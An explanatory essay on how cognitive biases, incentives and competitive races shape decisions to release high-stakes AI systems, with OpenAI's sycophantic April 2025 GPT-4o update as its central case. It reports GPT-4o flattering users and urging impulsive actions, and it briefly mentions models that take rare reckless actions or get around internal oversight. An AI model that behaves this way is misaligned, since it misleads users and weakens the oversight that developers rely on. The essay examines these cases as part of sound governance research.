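# Human cognitive biases in decisions to deploy high-stakes AI systems

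## How a decision to release an AI system is made

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems repeatedly have to decide whether a system is ready for use. A release decision is a choice to launch or update a system, run it inside the company, or give it new powers to act. Most release decisions are routine, and a mistake in one does little harm. Some concern high-stakes AI systems, meaning systems whose failure could cause death, large losses or irreversible damage.

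The people who decide whether to release an AI system have cognitive biases. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment that skews decisions in the same direction each time, so it doesn't cancel out over many decisions as random errors tend to. This matters most where there is tail risk, the risk from very unlikely and very bad outcomes, because someone who misjudges a rare event may not find out for years. Researchers have rarely observed an AI company's release committee at work. Outsiders know about these decisions from companies' own documents, journalists' interviews and lawsuits, and psychologists know about bias mostly from studies of laboratory subjects and other industries.

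### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, has published a detailed account of a release it came to regret. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began rolling out an update to the model on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

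The problem began during reinforcement learning, in which engineers had the model write answers, scored each one for correctness, safety and user approval, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, they added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

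Before a launch, OpenAI puts a candidate model through four kinds of check. In offline evaluations, engineers run the model on prepared tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, without involving users. In spot checks, which employees call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk with the model at length to get a feel for it. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in April 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users and with answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but more to track progress than to stop a release. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and the company looks at their ratings, which answers they prefer and how much they use it.

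The April update to ChatGPT generally did well in offline tests and in a user trial. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how engineers made many candidate versions and tried a handful of them on users. One version, which employees came to call HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no bad score to weigh against the good ones. The company launched the update rather than hold back a version with strong results because some testers felt something was wrong with it.

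Complaints came at once. Late on Sunday, April 27, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was also a release decision and involved much the same trade-off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too, but it had gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to lose.

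OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". The company had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. Afterwards it concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, and promised to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions.

### Launches, updates, internal use and new powers

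Public launches get the most attention of any release decision, but not necessarily the most care. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in a public launch in May 2024. The state of Florida alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI evaluated the model for one week when it needed months of testing, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. A launch can also happen in stages. In June 2026, OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first, at the request of the Trump administration, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

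Updates to existing models are more frequent than new models and easier to approve without much scrutiny. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to publish a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, as they must for a new one (Mayer Brown, 2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the release of an updated model as a possible trigger for a lighter round of testing. Under both rules, someone must judge whether a change is big enough to matter, and OpenAI misjudged this in April 2025.

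A company can also run a model internally long before any customer sees it. SB 53 also requires companies to address the risk of a model getting around internal oversight, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to give its staff access to a new model as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. For Claude Mythos Preview, in February 2026, it added a 24-hour review first. According to the model's system card (a safety document published by the developer), a team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen lightweight sets of tests in parallel, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and recommended going ahead. Anthropic discovered the worst behavior only later, while monitoring internal use. Very long working sessions are hard to imitate in a test, the worst actions were rare, and with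 only a day, the reviewers tended to focus on the most blatant failures.

The 24-hour review held back the model's access to agentic tools, which let an AI system take actions such as running code on the company's computers. Granting such access is a separate decision, because a model that is harmless when it only answers questions can be dangerous when it can delete files. Customers face this choice too. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners, it urged them not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. A company can also withdraw powers it has granted. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that in July 2026 OpenAI restored limited internal access to a model built for long, open-ended tasks, after pausing its use over failures that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

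### Judging a decision by its outcome

Anyone who looks back at the April update already knows how it ended, and that knowledge distorts judgment in two ways. One is hindsight bias, which is judging an outcome more foreseeable after it has happened than before. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias. He told some people how a scenario had turned out, then asked them what probability others who did not know the outcome would give it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave.

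Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people rate a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey had 20 students read about a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though the story was otherwise the same. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment online, in which 692 people each saw only one ending. It found a large gap, roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64. The participants were students and members of the public judging medical stories, so the numbers may not carry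 over to engineers judging software, but there is no obvious reason why engineers should be immune.

A bad outcome does not prove that a decision was bad, but it can be evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that results are useful evidence when people judging a decision cannot see what the decision maker knew, and that in a series of similar decisions each result helps them estimate the odds. Outsiders usually cannot see what an AI company knew. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), for example, lists who authorized the April update and what score it had to reach among its open questions. Courts may soon face the same difficulty. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that at least eight states sued the company in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT's harms were foreseeable. The suits go well beyond the April update, but anyone who rules on that claim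 will have to estimate how things looked beforehand while knowing what happened later.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake in the GPT-4o decision was to let automated tests and A/B trials overrule testers' informal "vibe checks". On this view, OpenAI trusted the test results too much because they were quantitative. The A/B test also had a flaw that anyone could have spotted in advance. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in a test of whether users like it, and a good result is almost no evidence that the model is not sycophantic. Worse, engineers had trained the model on thumbs-up clicks and then used thumbs-up clicks to check it. Sycophancy was already a known problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic,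 as Georgetown Law notes, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

There is a decent case for OpenAI's decision to release the update. Offline results were good and trial users liked the model, though some testers said it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Testers may feel that way about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI has not said how often such warnings are false alarms, so it is hard to judge how much weight this one deserved. The company could also reverse the release within days, which limits the damage, though not for users who have already acted on bad advice.

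The two main accounts conflict on one important point. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If the people who approved the launch knew of that discussion, it is much harder to argue that they weighed the evidence reasonably. But those employees were speaking months later, and hindsight can also distort memory. The public evidence makes bias in the final choice plausible but doesn't prove it. The criticism that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy is better supported, because the company had forbidden the behavior in writing and could have prepared to measure it well before anyone had to decide about HH.

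### The break-even probability

How seriously to take a vague warning depends on what is at stake, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose that a release brings a gain B if all goes well and a loss L if the system fails, that the chance of failure is p, and that not releasing brings nothing either way. The expected value of releasing is the average result over many such gambles:

(1 − p) × B − p × L = B − p × (B + L)

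Releasing the system has a positive expected value only if p, the chance of failure, is below B/(B + L), where B is the gain if the system works and L is the loss if it fails. This fraction is called the break-even probability. If the gain and the loss are equal, it is 50%, and a rough estimate of p is usually enough.

In an invented example, B is 1 and L is 999, so the break-even probability of failure is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Suppose the true chance of failure is 0.5%, but the committee believes it is 0.05%. The committee expects a gain of 0.5 from releasing the system, when the true expected value is a loss of 4. It would therefore release a system it should not, although either probability could be described as "very unlikely" in a meeting. A committee might make this mistake through overconfidence (thinking its estimates more accurate than they are) or because it lacked data. It probably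 would not discover the mistake, because a system with a 0.5% chance of failure works without failing 199 times in 200.

In real decisions, waiting is rarely worth exactly zero. If waiting causes a loss of C, the threshold rises to (B + C)/(B + L). If a short delay would allow a test that makes the release safer, waiting has value and the threshold falls. OpenAI described its choice in April 2025 as one between launching and withholding the update, but it could also have built a sycophancy test first. The loss L is also seldom a single figure, and where losses are heavy-tailed (a few extreme cases dominate the total), even the average is hard to estimate.

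Getting p right to within a factor of ten is hard. Since the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI has added a step to its pre-release review. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how engineers take recent conversations, have the candidate model write new replies, and count the bad ones to predict how often they will occur after release. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, which would seldom change a decision unless p were already close to the threshold. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The method predicts rates of bad replies, which are much easier to count than disasters, and even so it cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than one message in 200,000. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had sent one message a week, a fault at that rate would have occurred 2,500 times a week.

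## Whether bad releases come from errors of judgment or from incentives

A committee that estimates the chance of failure at 0.05% when it is really 0.5% may release a dangerous system by mistake. Another committee may know the chance is 0.5% and release the system anyway because other people would suffer most of the damage. An outsider would struggle to tell these decisions apart, but they call for different responses, since better estimates might stop the first committee and would make no difference to the second.

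### The case for errors of judgment

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, starts from the fact that hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. Even selfish companies and governments need a functioning world in which to pursue profit or power, so "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake". He considers how about a dozen well-known biases would affect people's judgment of such risks. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, do the same for AI with a longer list. Their literature review covers biases that seemed relevant to AI safety. They tested no AI developers and called for field research inside AI organizations. Most of the experiments behind both works used students or members of the public, so applying the results to release decisions takes some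 inference.

When people decide which tests to write before a release, they tend to think of dangers they have met before. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky describes research on flood plains, where the worst recent flood seemed to set an upper limit on the damage that people prepared for. When dams and levees made floods rarer, people apparently took fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage went up. An AI company whose past releases caused only small problems could similarly fail to prepare for larger ones. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that developers who notice a few obvious harms before a launch may set narrow goals for those and miss the rest. However, availability doesn't explain very well why OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, because that problem was already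 familiar.

Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes, can affect how people read the results. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in ascending order, and only 21% of people found it. Someone who thought the numbers had to go up by two would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and announce the wrong rule, although 8-10-12 fitted both rules. OpenAI's user trial of the April update had the same weakness, since users could be expected to like both a good model and a flattering one.

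The planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long a job will take, can reduce the time left for testing. Yudkowsky cites a study in which students finished a thesis, on average, 22 days later than they had expected and a week later than their worst-case prediction. In another study, only 45% of students finished an academic project by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting. Testing comes near the end of a project, so when the launch date is fixed, delays in earlier work shorten it. If a company plans 60 days of development and 20 days of testing, and development takes 75 days, only 5 days remain for testing. Incentives may also contribute, since the company may have chosen the launch date to beat a competitor.

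By the time tests reveal a serious problem, the company may have spent a lot of money on the model. That money is a sunk cost. It is gone whatever the company does next, so it should not affect the decision. The break-even formula, B/(B + L), leaves out the cost of training because the gain B and the loss L both lie in the future. People often count sunk costs anyway, and continue a project because they hate to have wasted what they put in. The link to AI releases is more speculative for this bias than for the others. Roy-Stang and Davies do not treat sunk costs as a separate bias, but they warn against relying on people to stop their own projects, even projects that look obviously unsafe to outsiders. They connect this with the ostrich effect, the tendency to avoid bad news. A company that refuses to cancel may also have a good reason, because when a model is nearly finished, a little more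 spending can bring in the whole gain.

Scope neglect means reacting in much the same way to harms of very different sizes. In one experiment, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In a study of risks from drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the number of deaths raised the amount people would pay only fourfold. Suppose a release would gain 1 if it went well and lose 999 if it ended in disaster. It would break even at a 0.1% chance of disaster. If the loss were 600 times larger, the break-even chance would fall to about 1 in 600,000. A committee that reacted as if the loss were only four times larger would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 4,000, which is 150 times too high. The real effect may be much smaller, because the studies measured what people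 would pay rather than how they estimated damage, and a committee can write down a figure for the loss.

Yudkowsky doubts that having a lot to lose does much to reduce companies' errors of judgment, because people in experiments on bias do not make mistakes on purpose. Paying them for right answers often leaves the bias in place, and he mentions an experiment in China that offered the equivalent of three months' salary. The evidence is more mixed than he suggests. Roy-Stang and Davies report that in one experiment a mild incentive cut the share of people who committed the conjunction fallacy (rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone) from 58% to 33%.

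A bigger problem for this view is that biases can work in either direction. The planning fallacy and scope neglect should lead to rash releases, but availability and confirmation bias could make people too cautious. Roy-Stang and Davies say that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may think AI is more dangerous than it is, and that a few safety failures may convince people that AI is uncontrollable. If these biases usually lead companies to release too early, something else must determine the direction, and the obvious candidate is the companies' own interests.

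### The case for incentives

Suppose that a company estimates every risk correctly but bears only a share s of the loss when a system fails. It breaks even when the probability of failure is B/(B + sL), where B is the gain from a successful release and L is the total loss from a failure. With a gain of 1, a loss of 999 and a share of 5%, the company's break-even probability is about 2%, while the probability for the world as a whole is still 0.1%. If the true chance of failure is 0.5%, the release has an expected value of about 0.75 to the company and −4 to everyone together. The company can therefore make a bad release without any error of judgment, and training its staff to estimate probabilities better would not prevent it.

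The example is a little unfair to the company because it gives the company all of the gain, when users benefit from AI systems too. A company that received 10% of the gain and bore 5% of the loss would have a break-even probability of about 0.2%, and one with equal shares of both would have the same threshold as everyone else. The gap between the two shares raises the company's threshold, and it is probably widest for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Lawsuits such as those that US states have brought against OpenAI would narrow the gap if they succeeded. The 5% is an invented figure, and nobody can estimate the real one with much confidence while courts are still deciding who pays for harm caused by AI systems.

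Competition raises the company's threshold further. If a delay would cost the company C in customers lost to a rival, it gains by releasing at any risk below (B + C)/(B + sL). With C equal to 1, the threshold rises from about 2% to about 4%. Society loses much less from the delay, since the customers still get a product from the rival.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far a race could push careful, well-informed people to give up safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's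 success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds a chance ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and loss are equal, which puts safety at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams (n) and more enmity (e) both make the race more dangerous. The race is safer when capability counts for more relative to risk-taking (a higher μ), because a team then gains less by reducing safety.

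Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make things worse. When every team knows every capability, the leader can see how close the next team is, and gives up safety to stay ahead. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
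| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages come entirely from the model's assumptions and are not estimates for real companies. The model has one race, one winner and one chance of disaster, whereas OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o were frequent and reversible. The model does show that a race can make disaster likely even if every team knows exactly what risk it is running.

Some accidents may happen without bad judgment or bad incentives. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that certain technologies, such as nuclear power, will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and they are tightly coupled, so a fault in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. The April update to ChatGPT fits only the first part of this description. The trouble came from a combination of changes,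 but staff had time to reverse the update. An AI system that can run code or delete files at high speed would fit Perrow's description better. Even then, someone has to decide to deploy it, and could take the likelihood of accidents into account.

An organization can also fail to act on a danger that several of its members have noticed. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. In groups of three, someone reported it only 38% of the time, and a person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. One explanation is that each person sees the others looking calm and concludes that nothing is wrong. The OpenAI testers who had vague doubts about the April update may each have been waiting for somebody else to object, though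 the problem may just have been hard to see.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Suppose five developers have each built a similar system that is too dangerous to release. All five want what is best for the world and none is biased, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the system safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. For N developers who each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

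People are bad at estimating how likely something is to happen at least once in several tries. Roy-Stang and Davies describe an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. They consistently preferred the first bet, which wins 48% of the time, to the second, which wins 52% of the time. A developer who thinks "each of us will probably get this right" could easily overlook how likely it is that at least one of them will get it wrong.

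The five developers may have been right on average, even though the one that released the system overestimated its safety. Only the most favorable judgment had any effect. Anyone who studies only the systems that reach the public will therefore keep finding developers that were too optimistic, and the industry will look biased. If the five had all agreed to abide by a majority vote, three of them would have had to make the mistake, and the chance of a release would have been under 1%.

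Bostrom and colleagues show that developers can also reduce the danger without talking to each other, by demanding stronger evidence when others are able to act. In their example, the true value of a project follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and so does the error in each person's estimate. Someone who is the only one able to act should go ahead if the estimate is above 0. If four people could each go ahead, each should do so only if their own estimate is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably would not have. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures.

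The 41% figure also depends on the developers making their mistakes independently. Real developers use similar tests and read the same research, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance of a bad release would be only 10%. The actual chance is presumably between 10% and 41%.

A similar effect can occur inside a single company. Bostrom and colleagues compare the unilateralist's curse with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. OpenAI similarly chose HH because it was the version that did best with users. When a company picks the highest of many scores, part of the winner's lead is usually luck or some quirk that raises the score without making the product better, which in HH's case was flattery. A team with no bias and no commercial motive could have made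 the same choice if it trusted the score.

### How interests distort judgment

People's interests can also change what they sincerely believe, through motivated reasoning. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's observation that people ask whether the evidence allows them to accept a conclusion they like, but whether it forces them to accept one they dislike. A manager who wants to launch may treat good user ratings as sufficient and a tester's unease as inconclusive without feeling dishonest.

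Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested how easily an interest can bias judgment. They gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a $100,000 lawsuit over a traffic accident, and randomly made half of them plaintiffs and half defendants. Before negotiating in pairs, the students guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same papers, and earned money or marks for a close guess. In the 26 control pairs, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, a gap of about 70% of the judge's actual award of $30,560. The students then had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, yet 35% of these pairs failed to agree.

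In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap in their guesses fell to $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle. Apparently the students had been neglecting evidence against their own side, even though it was in their papers and they stood to gain from guessing correctly. Because the roles were assigned at random, they caused the difference in guesses. A student who played the defendant would probably have made the opposite error as a plaintiff.

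The bias seems to arise while people are reading the evidence. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers and the economist Colin Camerer, people who learned their role before reading the case settled less often than people who learned it afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction, so the figures from the business students may well be too high. The people who evaluate a model at an AI company know who employs them, and usually when the launch is due, before they read the test results.

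Complicated evidence gives people more room to interpret it in their own favor. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate over a labor dispute and found that their ideas of a fair outcome favored their own side. Strikes lasted longer when this bias was larger, and extra background information increased the bias. Results from dozens of tests of an AI model, some good and some worrying, are at least as open to interpretation as a wage dispute.

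Experience does not seem to remove this self-serving bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found the same bias in judgments of fairness. But negotiators are open opponents, while staff at an AI company are supposed to be working together to find the truth. Spamann (2024) repeats a related objection, that these experiments may not apply to lawyers because arguing for a client may involve a different psychology from being the client. An employee who holds shares in the company is rather like a party to the case, while a salaried safety reviewer is perhaps more like an advocate or a judge.

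Auditors may be a closer comparison, because they judge companies they also want to keep as clients. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* suggests that an auditor who has argued that she can help a client succeed will find those arguments easier to remember when she later has to report on whether the client is likely to stay in business. An engineer who spent months persuading colleagues to build a model, and then sits on the committee that decides whether to release it, would be in a similar position.

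Competition can distort judgment as well as tempt people to take risks knowingly. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which people who heard good news about a technology's benefits lowered their estimate of its risks, though the news had no bearing on the risks. Time pressure made this effect much stronger. Roy-Stang and Davies add that people overestimate their control over events more in stressful and competitive settings, and suspect that this affects developers racing to release first. Neither finding comes from AI companies, but both make it less plausible that a company in a race would weigh the odds as coolly as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

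Incentives and errors of judgment can do more damage together than either can alone. The company that bears 5% of the loss, for example, gains by releasing at any risk up to about 2%. If the true risk is 5%, releasing is against even its own interest. But if its interest in launching leads it to believe that the risk is 1%, it will release anyway, and on average it will lose money too.

### Telling the causes apart

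The simplest evidence would come from comparing employees' private beliefs with the company's official risk assessment. Before a release, an outside researcher could ask employees for anonymous forecasts of a specific failure within, say, three months. If employees put the risk at 2% and the official figure was 0.1%, the company would probably be understating the risk in its reports. If both figures were 0.1% but such failures followed 2% of releases, people would have sincerely misjudged the risk. If both were 2% and the company released the system anyway, its incentives would be the first explanation to investigate.

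Collecting private forecasts from busy professionals is feasible. According to UCI News, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues surveyed 481 US lawyers about the outcomes they expected in their own real cases. In the GPT-4o case, the closest equivalent is the Slack channel about HH's sycophancy. It suggests that some staff were more worried than the launch decision implied, but vague worries are hard to compare with an official figure.

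To identify motivated reasoning, researchers would need people with different interests to judge the same evidence. Private forecasts would not be enough, because people who have persuaded themselves will give the same answer in private. Two rival developers could exchange test results. If each thought the other's system more dangerous than its makers did, interests would be the likely cause, as with the plaintiffs and defendants. If everyone underestimated the danger of both systems, a shared bias or a gap in the tests would be more likely. Forecasts from developers that decided against release would also help, because if all the forecasts together were accurate on average, that would point to the unilateralist's curse.

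A law that made companies pay for more of the damage their AI systems cause could provide a natural experiment. If companies became more cautious while their risk estimates stayed the same, they must have known about the risks all along. If their estimates rose without new evidence about the systems, that would be a sign of motivated reasoning. Severe failures are too rare to check forecasts of them directly, so researchers would have to start with common ones, such as the rates of bad replies that OpenAI already predicts before a release.

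## Whether to limit the possible damage first or to release and learn

A company can count common failures and learn from them, but it must also decide what to do about disasters that have never happened. Some people, most famously the former options trader and writer on probability Nassim Nicholas Taleb, argue that it should first limit the damage a release could do, because nobody can estimate the odds of a disaster well enough to rely on them. Others argue that developers learn what is dangerous mainly by releasing systems in small steps and seeing what goes wrong. OpenAI has made this its policy, and scholars made similar arguments about other technologies decades ago.

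### Black swans and heavy tails

Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan* defines a black swan as an event that lies outside what people expected, has an extreme effect, and seems explicable afterwards. His example is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for 1,000 days and then kills. Each meal gives the turkey more evidence that people are kind, so it has the most evidence just before it dies. An AI company that has never had a disaster can't be sure that it is safer than the turkey, because its record would look the same if its first disaster were a month away.

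How strongly a good record suggests safety depends on how losses are distributed. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes thin tails from heavy tails, which it calls fat. Human weight has thin tails. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so one more person hardly changes the total weight of a crowd. Wealth has heavy tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion combined. Losses from pandemics and financial crises also have heavy tails, so the largest one can do more harm than all the others combined.

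The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, or power law. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the chance that a loss is greater than x is

P(loss > x) = x^(−α)

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they grow, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.1, the median loss is 2^(1/1.1), or about 1.9, while the mean is α/(α − 1), or 11. About 93% of losses, or 1 − 11^(−1.1), fall below the mean. The table compares this with a thin-tailed (exponential) distribution that has the same minimum and mean.

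| | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss | 1 | 1 |
| Mean loss | 11 | 11 |
| Median loss | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Losses below the mean | 63% | 93% |
| Chance that a loss is above 1,024 | Practically zero | 1 in 2,048 |

In the heavy-tailed case, only one loss in 2,048 is above 1,024, but these losses contribute half of the mean. A company with 200 past incidents has a 91% chance of never having had a loss that large. If it hasn't, the expected average of its recorded losses is about 5.5, half the true mean, so even careful records will make its systems look safer than they are. With thin tails, 200 incidents would usually give an average between 10 and 12.

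The mean is also very sensitive to the exponent. It is 6 if α is 1.2 and 21 if α is 1.05, and a company with 200 incidents could not tell these exponents apart with any confidence. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of the recorded losses never stabilizes because occasionally a new loss is large enough to raise it again.

Taleb and colleagues argue that heavy tails come from interdependence. Many independent local failures tend to average out, but when each failure can set off others, a small one can grow into a disaster. Economic data were calm from the 1980s until the financial crisis of 2008, a period economists called the "great moderation". Financial firms were becoming more dependent on each other during those years, but the data did not show it.

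### Ruin and the precautionary principle

Taleb and colleagues are most concerned with ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover. A gambler who loses everything has to stop playing, and an extinct species does not come back. A tiny risk of ruin looks reasonable each time people take it, but it becomes large if they keep taking it. A risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 10% over 1,000 exposures, 63% over 10,000 and 99% over 50,000.

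Later gains cannot make up for ruin. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes all his money on a bet that triples it 90% of the time and loses it 10% of the time. After 20 rounds, his expected wealth is more than 400 million times what he started with, but there is an 88% chance that he has nothing. This average is so high because the 12% of gamblers who never lose become extremely rich. Humanity is like a single gambler and cannot share the winnings of luckier ones.

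Taleb and colleagues derive a version of the precautionary principle from this. They argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking large-scale ruin without near-certainty that it is safe, and that those who want to take it must supply the proof. They treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so even a very small chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They also reject waiting for evidence of harm, because evidence of ruin would come only once the disaster had happened.

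Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only to harm that could spread worldwide and could not be reversed. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear energy because they consider its dangers local and well studied. They also approve of small changes with extensive real-world testing, which they say is how the internet and Wikipedia grew. By this standard, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would not have needed near-certainty of safety before release, though a model that could help someone create a pandemic virus probably would.

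Their main example of something too dangerous to allow, genetically modified crops, shows how hard the principle is to apply. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would presumably reply that a lack of evidence does little to rule out a rare and ruinous event. That is a fair point, but nobody can then say how many safe years, or what kind of test, would be enough. An AI company told to prove its system safe would face the same problem.

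The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change without assuming that any single disaster is infinitely bad. His dismal theorem, from a 2009 paper, concerns how much people should give up now to have a little more in a future that might be catastrophically poor. In a standard economic model, an extra dollar becomes about four times as valuable each time income halves. Worse catastrophes are also less likely, which limits the total value of the extra money if their probability falls fast enough. Weitzman argued that people's estimates should instead have a heavy tail, in which the probability falls slowly, because they have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes.

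Suppose, for example, that the chance of income halving n times is proportional to 1/n³. Eleven halvings are then only 25% less likely than ten, but the extra dollar is four times as valuable after eleven as after ten. Probability multiplied by value keeps growing as the catastrophes get worse, so the sum over all of them is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything they have now for a little more security later.

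Weitzman did not recommend that. The expected loss is finite if there is a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be, but it then depends heavily on where the limit is. The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem needs special assumptions, such as that a dollar's value rises without limit as income approaches zero. His objection weakens the theorem, but a committee that estimates the expected loss from a high-stakes AI system still has to choose a worst case. If the distribution of losses has a heavy tail, that choice may affect the estimate more than all the committee's data.

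### The case for releasing and learning

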